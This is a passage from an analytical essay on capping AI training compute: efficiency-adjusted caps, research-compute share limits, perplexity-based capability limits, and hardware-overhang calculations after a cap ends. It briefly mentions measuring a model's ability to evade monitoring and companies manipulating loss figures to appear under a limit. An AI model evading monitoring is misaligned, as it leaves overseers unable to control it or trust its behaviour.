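next year's cap = this year's cap × (permitted growth in effective compute ÷ measured gain in efficiency)

One of Nardo's commenters suggested measuring progress with a basket of the tests that developers use to compare models, and Nardo likened this to how economists measure inflation. The basket would have to change as people used AI for new things. The same commenter warned that developers would have a reason to move into areas the tests didn't cover.

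A small error in the measured gain compounds each year. If regulators assumed a threefold annual gain and the true figure was 3.5, effective compute would be 17 percent higher than they intended after one year and 59 percent higher after three.

### Whether algorithmic progress needs more compute

Developers test new methods by training models with them, so a shortage of compute could also slow algorithmic progress. How much a cap would slow it depends on whether researchers mainly need many experiments or very large ones. A cap on the compute used in each training run would forbid only the very large experiments.

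#### The number of experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a product of experiments. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments, then:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ determines how strongly extra compute speeds up discovery, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. To keep algorithms improving at a constant rate, developers must therefore keep increasing their experimental compute.

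Whitfill and colleagues apply this to a measure from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of all research compute, for training and experiments, halves the growth rate of task length. If progress also depends on the number of researchers, and that number keeps growing at its own pace, the growth rate falls by about 45 percent. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, their model predicts that AI models will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the earlier trend continued.

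The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. This supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. Historical trends don't settle that question either, because compute, the number of researchers and capabilities all grew together. The model also assumes that AI researchers couldn't speed up progress without extra compute.

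If the model is right, the threefold gain from algorithms each year partly reflects rapid growth in experimental compute. If experimental compute has grown fivefold a year, like training compute, then λ/β is 0.48 ÷ 0.70, or 0.68. If it grew only as fast as recent chip sales, by 0.40 OOM a year, algorithms would improve by 0.68 × 0.40, or 0.27 OOM a year. That is a factor of 1.9 a year, or 6.5 over three years, compared with 27 if the threefold yearly gains continued.

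In that example, slower growth in chip supply causes the whole reduction. A cap on each run might even speed up algorithmic progress, because developers could do more experiments with the chips they had reserved for larger runs. Small experiments would be useful, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did.

#### The size of experiments

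Large training runs may matter because some methods help little in small models and much more in large ones (Gundlach et al., 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would gain little and might not notice the method's value.

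Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also argue that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In Davidson's example, the new design gives a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP but only a 10 percent gain to a developer capped at 10²⁰ FLOP. A regulator should therefore measure efficiency gains at the size of run the cap allows.

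Earlier work found little sign of this effect. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) tested whether newer methods changed how quickly performance improves with scale, and judged the change negligible. Their main estimate therefore assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against that assumption as conclusive.

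To illustrate the consequences, that paper contrasts two models of capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute:

standard model: *C* = *A* × *T*

extreme scale-dependent model: *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In the extreme model, better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose *A* equals *T* when a fixed cap begins, and *A* then grows 27-fold in three years. Capability grows 27-fold in the standard model but doesn't grow at all in the extreme model. If the cap then ends and training compute rises 27-fold, capability ends up 729 times its starting level in both models. The whole increase comes after the cap ends in the extreme model, compared with only a factor of 27 in the standard model. So if algorithms depend on scale, a cap is more effective while it lasts, but the jump afterwards is larger, provided that researchers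 can still find the large-scale methods without large runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work within it, and progress could continue. No developer has worked for years under a binding cap, so past data can't show how much researchers would adapt.

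Davidson thinks greater scale contributes little to algorithmic progress as AI companies probably measure it. If a company compares methods every few months, its training runs grow only slightly between comparisons, so most of the measured gain must come from something else. Davidson was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the argument is also a reason to think that much of the progress would survive a cap set near the current frontier. It applies less well to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would return developers to a scale they left years ago.

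Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that a developer can advance the frontier without record-sized runs. It doesn't show that progress needs little compute, because the company could run many experiments before each final run. McCandlish called compute an important foundation of AI research, but expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs didn't grow much. Gains over three years under a fixed cap could be well below 27-fold if experiments need to be large, or above it if AI makes researchers much more productive. Regulators who must choose a number in advance would be safer planning for at least a 27-fold gain, since overestimating algorithmic progress would make a cap too strict rather than too weak.

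### Limiting the share of compute used for development

If experiments drive progress, regulators could limit total research compute instead of the size of each run. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposes such a limit. Each leading company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

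Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so AI Futures would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The safety requirement might start at 5 percent and rise once the publication rules worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise their work for customers could feed back into development.

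A limit on the share of compute a company uses for research lets its research compute grow with its total compute. Cutting the share from 64 percent, the starting point in Larsen and Dean's example, to 5 percent would reduce research compute by a factor of about 13. If the company's total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the old level in 2.8 years. AI Futures assumes that some safety research would also improve capabilities, equivalent to using another 5 percent of compute for research, which would shorten the recovery to two years.

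A share limit also does not prevent large runs. Five percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about half of Grok 4's total, though OpenAI would have had none of that share left for experiments during that time.

AI Futures recognises that a constant share would slow progress mostly while models were still relatively weak, but it would prefer the extra time later, when the risks are greater. It recommends adjusting the shares based on auditors' measurements of the models' capabilities. Alternatively, companies could use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. AI Futures' modelling suggests that this would allow faster progress at first and slow it more once AI did much of the research. Neither rule would limit the number of chips, and AI Futures warns that spare compute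 could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed.

### Limiting capability

A limit on capability applies to the trained model, so it doesn't require predicting algorithmic progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.91 means a typical probability of 40 percent, and 0.69 means 50 percent.

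*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

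Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity measures only pretraining, so it misses improvements from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (log-perplexity) but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

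Kaplan also argued that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

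OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 1,040. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65, and the second is already past Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models seem closer to the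 limit. OpenAI employees answered that companies could easily correct for this, for example by dividing the total log-loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether a capability limit is better than a compute cap. One METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considered perplexity much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred compute caps because a company that stopped at a capability limit could keep improving its algorithms, and the slowdown would probably end suddenly if another country stole them.

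Stein-Perlman's objection also applies to hardware. If the limit is a fixed level of capability and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer needs one twenty-seventh of the compute to train a model at the limit. The largest useful training run shrinks while the stock of chips keeps growing, so the hardware overhang grows by 0.48 OOM a year more than it would under a fixed compute cap. When the limit rises, developers can run the algorithms they have kept improving on the unused chips.

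## Calculating the unused computing power that builds up under a cap

Under a training cap, companies' chip orders would depend on how much of the world's AI computing power now goes into training, and on who pays for the rest.

### Who uses AI chips, and for what

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-supplied developers were using at the end of 2025, on owned or rented chips. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating at the time.

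| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the total. If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, only 12 million were operating and the share was 51 percent, so "under half" is likely but not certain. Epoch AI thinks the other users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models, and makers of systems for video, biology and robotics. Recommendation systems also use many chips. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing power in mid-2025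 went to choosing posts and advertisements, which a training cap would hardly affect.

The leading developers' share of new chips is larger than their share of the existing stock. During 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew from 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's from 0.21 million to 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Together they took about 22 percent of the computing power installed that year and had 18 percent of the operating stock at the end of it.

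OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes experiments as well as training. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its 2025 compute budget on R&D, or $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion on inference, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*. The latest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock market listing. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Smaller developers can spend an even larger share on R&D. Voronoi's figures imply that it took 78 percent of compute spending at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai.

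However, most R&D compute goes to experiments. The final training runs that Denain and Wu examined used 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute. If all five leading developers put between half and two thirds of their compute into R&D, they used 19 to 26 percent of the world's AI computing power for R&D and only 2 to 6 percent for final training runs. This treats shares of spending as shares of computing power, which is accurate enough for this estimate. Even if a cap eliminated all these runs and nobody found another use for the chips, demand for AI computing power would fall by only a few percent.

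### Whether a cap would reduce chip orders

A cap could have a much larger effect through revenue and investment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. These companies place most of the chip orders, based on what they expect to use or rent out over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from such companies.

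Inference gives the owners a strong reason to keep buying chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If less than a third of that compute served customers, as was the case over the half-year, then less than $1.9 billion of compute supported all of that revenue. At that margin, a developer that had to give up a large training run could profitably use the chips to serve more customers, as long as there were customers waiting. Sevilla's estimates of demand suggest there are plenty, and by May 2026 the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

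A competitor may quickly take up chips that their owner doesn't need for training. In 2026, SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Forlini reports that the deals could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. This is limited evidence of what would happen under a cap, because Anthropic uses most of its compute for R&D and the cap would also apply to Anthropic.

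Contracts would also delay any fall in orders. Anthropic has committed to spend $417 billion on compute under agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 and last from one to 20 years, and another $125–150 billion under agreements that start between 2028 and 2031. The cloud companies and chipmakers that sign such agreements have little reason to cancel their own orders in the first year of a cap.

The argument that orders would fall draws on the same prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) points out that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects a slowdown in the company's growth, to 45 percent in the third quarter, with a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If customers pay mainly for better models, a cap that stopped the improvement would reduce the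 revenue growth that has to pay for these chips.

Both facts are weaker evidence than they seem. When a company releases a better model every few months, its customers will mostly use the newest one, whether or not they would have left without it. The customers Anthropic failed to win in the third quarter could go to OpenAI, but under a cap that applied to everyone, no competitor could pull ahead by doing a larger training run. Developers could also still release better models by improving their algorithms. A more serious risk is that slower developers would catch up with the leaders and competition would push prices down. Lower prices would increase use, but that might not make up for the lost profit.

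Investors could react sooner than customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes laboratories planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Such plans need lenders and shareholders who expect rapid growth to continue. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) adds that Anthropic must pay for its compute even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Such a developer can't cut much of what it has already agreed to buy, so it would cut new orders.

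A cap would probably slow the growth of chip orders after a year or more, rather than push orders below their present level. This judgement rests heavily on one company's accounts, and nobody has seen how investors behave under a binding cap. Calculating the overhang for several levels of chip output is therefore better than relying on one forecast.

### Three years under a cap

Suppose that chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for a long time, that the stock has grown at the same rate, and that no chips retire. A cap then takes effect at the size of the largest training run so far and lasts three years. If sales keep growing, the stock multiplies by:

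2.5³ = 15.6

If chipmakers instead keep output at its rate on the day the cap begins, the stock grows in a straight line. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year is, at any moment, growing at a yearly rate of ln(2.5), or 0.916, times its current size. After three years of constant output, it has multiplied by:

1 + (3 × 0.916) = 3.75

Real sales are close to this. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter of 2025 that add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 18 million a year. Chipmakers had sold 20 million in total by the end of that quarter, so the annual rate was 0.90 times the total. Three more years at 18 million a year would have brought the total to 74 million, 3.7 times the 20 million already sold.

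"Frozen output" could also mean output held at the previous year's total. In a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, the previous year's sales make up 60 percent of the total, so three more years of sales at that level would multiply the stock by only 2.8. A treaty that froze output would have to specify which starting rate it meant.

If production stops, the stock of chips stays the same size. Dividing each result by the cap's growth factor gives the factor by which the gap between what the chips could do and what the cap allows changes. The growth factor is 1 for a fixed cap. For a cap that rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it is 10^0.6, or about 3.98, over the three years.

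| Chip output during the cap | Growth of the stock | Gap under a fixed cap | Gap under a cap rising 0.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | × 15.6 | × 15.6 | × 3.9 |
| Stays at its first-day rate | × 3.75 | × 3.75 | × 0.94 |
| Stops | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.25 |

The total overhang is the number in the table multiplied by the headroom that existed on the first day. Colossus 2 could do about nine times as much computation in 100 days as Grok 4's training took. With a cap at Grok 4's level, after three years of growing output, developers could therefore do a run about 140 times the size of the fixed cap or 35 times the size of the rising one. With constant output, it would be 34 times the fixed cap or 8.5 times the rising one. Even if production had stopped and the cap had risen fourfold, they could still do a run 2.3 times the size of the cap. A number below 1 in the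 table therefore means that the overhang has shrunk but not necessarily disappeared.

The multiplication works only if the share of the world's chips that one developer can use for a training run stays the same. In Epoch AI's projections, the largest single site's share barely changes until early 2028, which supports this assumption. If customers used more of the chips, the overhang available immediately would be smaller, though developers could take some of those chips back later.

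With constant output and a rising cap, the gap grows before it shrinks, which the third-year figure alone does not show. In the first year, the stock grows by 92 percent and the cap by 58 percent. The gap peaks at 1.21 times its original size after about 13 months, is still 1.13 times that size after two years, and returns to its original size only after about two years and eight months. If the cap collapsed after one year, the overhang would be larger than on the first day.

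If chip output stayed constant, the cap would have to rise by 0.19 OOM a year for the gap to be the same size after three years. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the cap would have to rise by 0.40 OOM a year.

### When chips retire

The published totals don't account for chips being retired, so anyone who wants to include retirement has to guess how long chips last. The table shows how much the stock grows in three years if every chip retires at the same age.

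| Age at retirement | Output keeps growing | Output stays constant | Output stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | × 15.6 | × 3.75 | × 1 |
| Six years | × 15.6 | × 3.7 | × 0.94 |
| Four years | × 15.6 | × 3.4 | × 0.62 |

Retirement doesn't change the figures in the column for growing output, because new chips, retired chips and the stock all grow at the same rate. It only makes the stock slightly smaller on every date. If production stops and chips last four years, the stock falls by 38 percent in three years and to zero by the end of the fourth.

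The four-year case probably overstates the loss. Leading chips typically drop out of frontier training after about four years, but they can still run models for customers, which frees newer chips for training. Owners would also keep old chips longer if they couldn't buy replacements.

### When orders fall

If the five leading developers bought no more computing power for R&D and nobody else wanted the chips, chip orders would fall by about a quarter. If orders then grew 2.5-fold a year from that lower level, the stock would be 12 times larger after three years instead of 15.6. Even this extreme assumption about who would stop buying shrinks the overhang by only 0.12 OOM.

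A change in the growth rate has a larger effect because it compounds. If investors held their spending at its current level and performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, the computing power sold would still rise by 49 percent a year. The stock of computing power would then grow 6.3-fold.

| Orders after the cap begins | Gap under a fixed cap | Gap under a cap rising 0.2 OOM a year |
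|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | × 15.6 | × 3.9 |
| Fall by a quarter, then grow 2.5-fold a year | × 12 | × 3.0 |
| Grow twofold a year | × 10 | × 2.6 |
| Grow 1.49-fold a year, with flat spending | × 6.3 | × 1.6 |
| Stay constant | × 3.75 | × 0.94 |
| Halve, then stay constant | × 2.4 | × 0.60 |

Flat spending is a much milder restriction than flat output. The rising cap would shrink the overhang over three years only if orders almost stopped growing. That would require a severe loss of investor confidence, or a limit on chip manufacturing like those some governments and researchers have considered.

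### With actual stock data

The example so far assumes a stock that has always grown at one rate, but the real stock tripled in 2025. About 43 million H100-equivalents should be operating at the end of 2026, including about 27 million installed that year. If yearly installations keep growing 2.5-fold, they will be about 68 million in 2027, 169 million in 2028 and 422 million in 2029. The stock would then reach about 700 million by the end of 2029, 16.3 times the 2026 figure.

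If installations grew smoothly during 2026, owners would be adding chips at a yearly rate of about 41 million by December. At that rate, the stock would reach about 167 million after three years, 3.9 times its starting size. If owners instead installed 27 million each year, the same number as in 2026, the stock would reach 124 million, or 2.9 times its starting size.

The operating stock would keep growing for a while after a halt in production, because some chips already delivered would still be waiting for installation. If installation takes a quarter, about 12 million H100-equivalents are waiting, and installing them would raise the stock to 55 million, 1.3 times its starting size. An inspector who counted only operating chips on the day of the halt would miss them.

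These results are close to those in the simple example, and an error in the 43 million figure would not change them much. The multiples depend on the ratio of new chips to old ones, which analysts know better than the total. If every chip count were a quarter too low, correcting the error would raise the stock and the yearly additions by the same proportion, leaving the multiples unchanged.

The growth forecast changes the answer more. In the central forecast based on manufacturing capacity, yearly installations grow 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028. If they grow 1.7-fold again in 2029, the stock will reach about 375 million, 8.7 times its size at the end of 2026. The gap would then grow 8.7-fold under a fixed cap and 2.2-fold under a rising one. These figures are more realistic than 15.6 and 3.9, even if the cap has no effect on orders. A cap would have to rise by 0.31 OOM a year to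 keep pace with the stock.

### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how much the overhang changes, in orders of magnitude, when one choice or estimate differs from the simple example and the others stay the same.

| What changes | From | To | Difference in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level of the cap | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 |
| Chip output | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Stopped | 1.2 |
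| Chip output | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Constant | 0.62 |
| Schedule of the cap | Fixed | Rising 0.2 OOM a year | 0.60 |
| Length of a fixed cap | Three years | Four years | 0.40 |
| Spending on chips | Growing 68 percent a year | Flat | 0.39 |
| Growth of chip output and stock | 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year | 0.36 |
| Lifetime of chips, with constant output | Unlimited | Four years | 0.04 |

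The size of the overhang in the three-year example depends most on the assumption about chip output. Constant output and a rising cap each reduce the overhang by about a factor of four, so a government that could achieve only one would get a similar result from either. Together they keep the overhang from growing over the three years. Chip retirement can usually be ignored unless production stops.

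Chip output is also hard to predict under a cap. Analysts can check forecasts of factory capacity against machine orders and construction schedules, but they have no comparable evidence on how much investors would spend if training runs stopped growing. If spending kept growing at its recent rate, the overhang could be 2.5 times as large as it would be if spending stayed flat. An estimate of the overhang should therefore state its assumption about spending as clearly as its assumption about the cap.

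The overhang depends more on the starting level of the cap, which governments choose, than on any forecast. A low cap creates most of its overhang on the first day. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, Colossus 2 alone could complete a training run 4,500 times the legal maximum in 100 days. If chip output then grew 2.5-fold a year under a fixed cap, that multiple would be about 70,000 after three years. If chip production had stopped on the day the treaty took effect, it would still be 4,500.

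## Judging how quickly developers could use it when the cap ends

Suppose a cap limits training runs to Grok 4's level, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. On the central forecast of chip supply, developers would by then have enough chips for a run about 78 times the size of the cap. How soon anyone would finish such a run also depends on engineering, data, money and law.

### Catching up or resuming

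Without the cap, the largest training run might have grown 3.5-fold a year, making it 43 times larger by the end of 2029. Zach Stein-Perlman's essay on the cruxes for AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what developers do after the cap ends. In the first, they return to an underlying curve of progress, so their next run is 43 times the size of the cap. In the second, they resume growing at the old rate from where they stopped, so a three-year cap delays everything by three years and the 43-fold run comes at the end of 2032. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

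What a leading company loses by pausing alone also depends on whether it can catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If it can, it keeps most of its lead, but if it can only resume from where it stopped, it loses a month of lead for each month of pause.

Developers also need enough chips to catch up fully. In this example they would have plenty, but if chip output had stayed constant during the cap, their largest training run could be only about 35 times the size of the cap.

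In an intermediate case, suppose each new run can be ten times the size of the last, and that preparing it, training the model and learning from the result takes nine months. Developers would then pass 43 times the cap with their second run, after 18 months. In all three cases, the world gets 36 extra months with models at the capped level. In exchange, it gets less time with the stronger models between the cap and the 43-fold run. Without a cap, developers would have spent 36 months working through that range.

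| Growth after the cap | Months to reach 43 times the cap | Months lost with stronger models | Months gained ÷ months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full catch-up in one 100-day run | 3 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Tenfold steps of nine months | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Old rate of 3.5-fold a year | 36 | 0 | no loss |

The last column gives a break-even point. With tenfold steps, the cap is worthwhile for safety if a month of work with the stronger models is worth less than two months with the capped ones. With full catch-up, the cap is worthwhile only if the stronger models are barely more useful than the capped ones. So people who agree about the size of the overhang can still disagree about the cap if they differ on how fast developers would use the overhang or how much safety researchers learn from stronger models.

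### What slows a developer down

Developers learn from each large run how to do the next. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, but can't say how much better. In 2023 Stein-Perlman also asked whether a laboratory could do a 10²⁸ run quickly at all. Colossus 2 now has enough chips to do one in about seven months, so the remaining doubt is how good the resulting model would be.

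A cap on each run would let developers keep some of the relevant skills. At full size, Colossus 2 would take about 11 days to reach a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so engineers could legally practice on the whole cluster for a week. They would learn how to connect the chips and recover from failures, but not whether a much larger model stays stable after two months of training or which methods work only at that scale.

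xAI's history suggests that a developer can skip some steps. The company was founded in 2023, and two years later it had trained Grok 4, the largest run on record. But xAI could hire people who had worked on large runs elsewhere and read what other companies had published. After a long cap nobody would have done the intermediate runs, so no company could borrow the experience.

A cap could also slow algorithmic progress. If research compute drives that progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, developers who did less research during the cap can't make up the lost discoveries just by switching on more chips. A cap that doesn't restrict experiments would slow progress much less. Barnett found that the resources needed for the more demanding innovations double each year, so a longer cap would probably block more of them.

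A commenter on AI Impacts' essay suggested the opposite, that developers who couldn't use more compute might look harder for efficient methods. Some of those methods would also work at large scale, so developers could end up with better models than if compute had grown smoothly. Stein-Perlman replied that it was hard to see why laboratories would pursue such methods only when they couldn't scale up, since they already have good reason to look for them.

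The data supply would probably help developers catch up. If they enlarge the model and its training data together, a run 43 times larger needs about 6.6 times as much data, which they would have years to prepare. AI Futures warns that even during a complete training pause, companies might generate data in advance, and engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. However, Stein-Perlman points out that better models produce better data, including records of how people use them, and a capped developer would miss some of that.

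Once the chips are installed, money matters less because the largest expense of the next training run is already paid. The developer mainly has to shift chips to that run from customers and experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this reallocation alone could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one to two years. Long contracts with customers would slow the reallocation.

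If governments replaced the fixed cap at the end of 2029 with one that rose 3.5-fold a year, they would impose the resume model even if developers could scale up faster. But the unused chips would still exist, and developers would still be tempted to break the limit. Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide what will follow a cap when they introduce it, and prefers a gradually rising cap or safety audits of training runs to a cap that expires with nothing to replace it.

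### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) makes the best-known argument that an overhang could make a pause dangerous. It considers a halt at the level of GPT-4. In Belrose's account, researchers do alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend, by testing a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, with help from the previous generation of models. A sudden jump in capability leaves little time for this, so Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps.

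Most proposals for a pause leave out hardware, because chips have many other uses and are politically harder to restrict. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, for a gain of 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose argued that lifting it in stages would help only partly, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also thought a careful schedule was unlikely, because countries outside the pause would catch up and those inside it would come under pressure to end it quickly.

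Researchers would meanwhile have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study. Belrose compared this to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on and, in Belrose's view, achieved very little. The essay also predicted that a pause would push research underground or into countries with weaker safety rules.

Belrose's hardware figures are low for a short pause. Doubling every 2.5 years means 2.3-fold growth over three years, while the central forecast has the stock of computing power growing 8.7-fold, because companies also spend more. The objection to a phase-out is weaker, because it holds only if governments want developers to return to the old curve. If the cap rises at the old rate, legal training compute never grows faster than before, although governments would have to enforce the cap for as long as the gap remained.

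Commenters on the essay disputed the kind of pause Belrose had in mind. One said a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits was a straw man. On that view, a pause is useful only if governments use the time to set up rules that continue afterwards.

Stein-Perlman, answering Belrose, accepted that an overhang could shorten the time with powerful models but expected a smaller jump. In 2023 developers had only recently spent more than $10 million on a single run, although they could have afforded far more. Something besides the price of chips was holding them back, perhaps poor returns from making a model hundreds of times larger than any before it, or difficulty using a huge cluster efficiently. Those obstacles would still exist after a pause. This is a good point and still applies, since training Grok 4 took only about a ninth of the compute Colossus 2 could supply in 100 days.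 But after a cap ends, fear of rivals may lead a company to accept more waste than it would if it were growing at its own pace.

### The delay itself

A pause also delays dangerous AI, which is its purpose. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, calls the overhang a second-order effect and argues that people shouldn't presume it outweighs the delay. A critic who claims that a pause does net harm needs to show both that most alignment progress comes from studying nearly superhuman models and that the rebound is fast enough to leave researchers with less useful time overall.

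The post gives two reasons to doubt the rebound. First, a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives progress, including chip factories, chip design, research and new researchers. Second, many of the steps have to happen in order, so using up the overhang might take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have. If AI would have gone from fairly capable to superhuman in two years without a pause, the rebound would have to take months, or a year at most, to make that period much shorter.

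A commenter on the post calculated a much larger jump. Three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as fast as the last, would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much compute after three years. Better algorithms would multiply that by another 64, and doubling the budget each year would multiply it by 8, for a total of about 32,000. The growth rates measured since then give three-year factors of only 3.3 from cheaper computing power, 4.7 from higher spending and 27 from better algorithms. Their product is about 420, which is still a very large jump, but it means the commenter's figure is nearly 80 times too high.

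Other commenters disputed the claim about demand, saying that people would keep using existing models and that limits on how fast factories can expand matter more than orders from a few laboratories. One thought that a pause covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem. Data on who uses AI chips support them on the direct effect, since final training runs use only a few percent of the world's AI computing power. Investors' response is much less certain. The better reason to expect a slower rebound is the argument about steps that must happen in order, which doesn't depend on chip demand.

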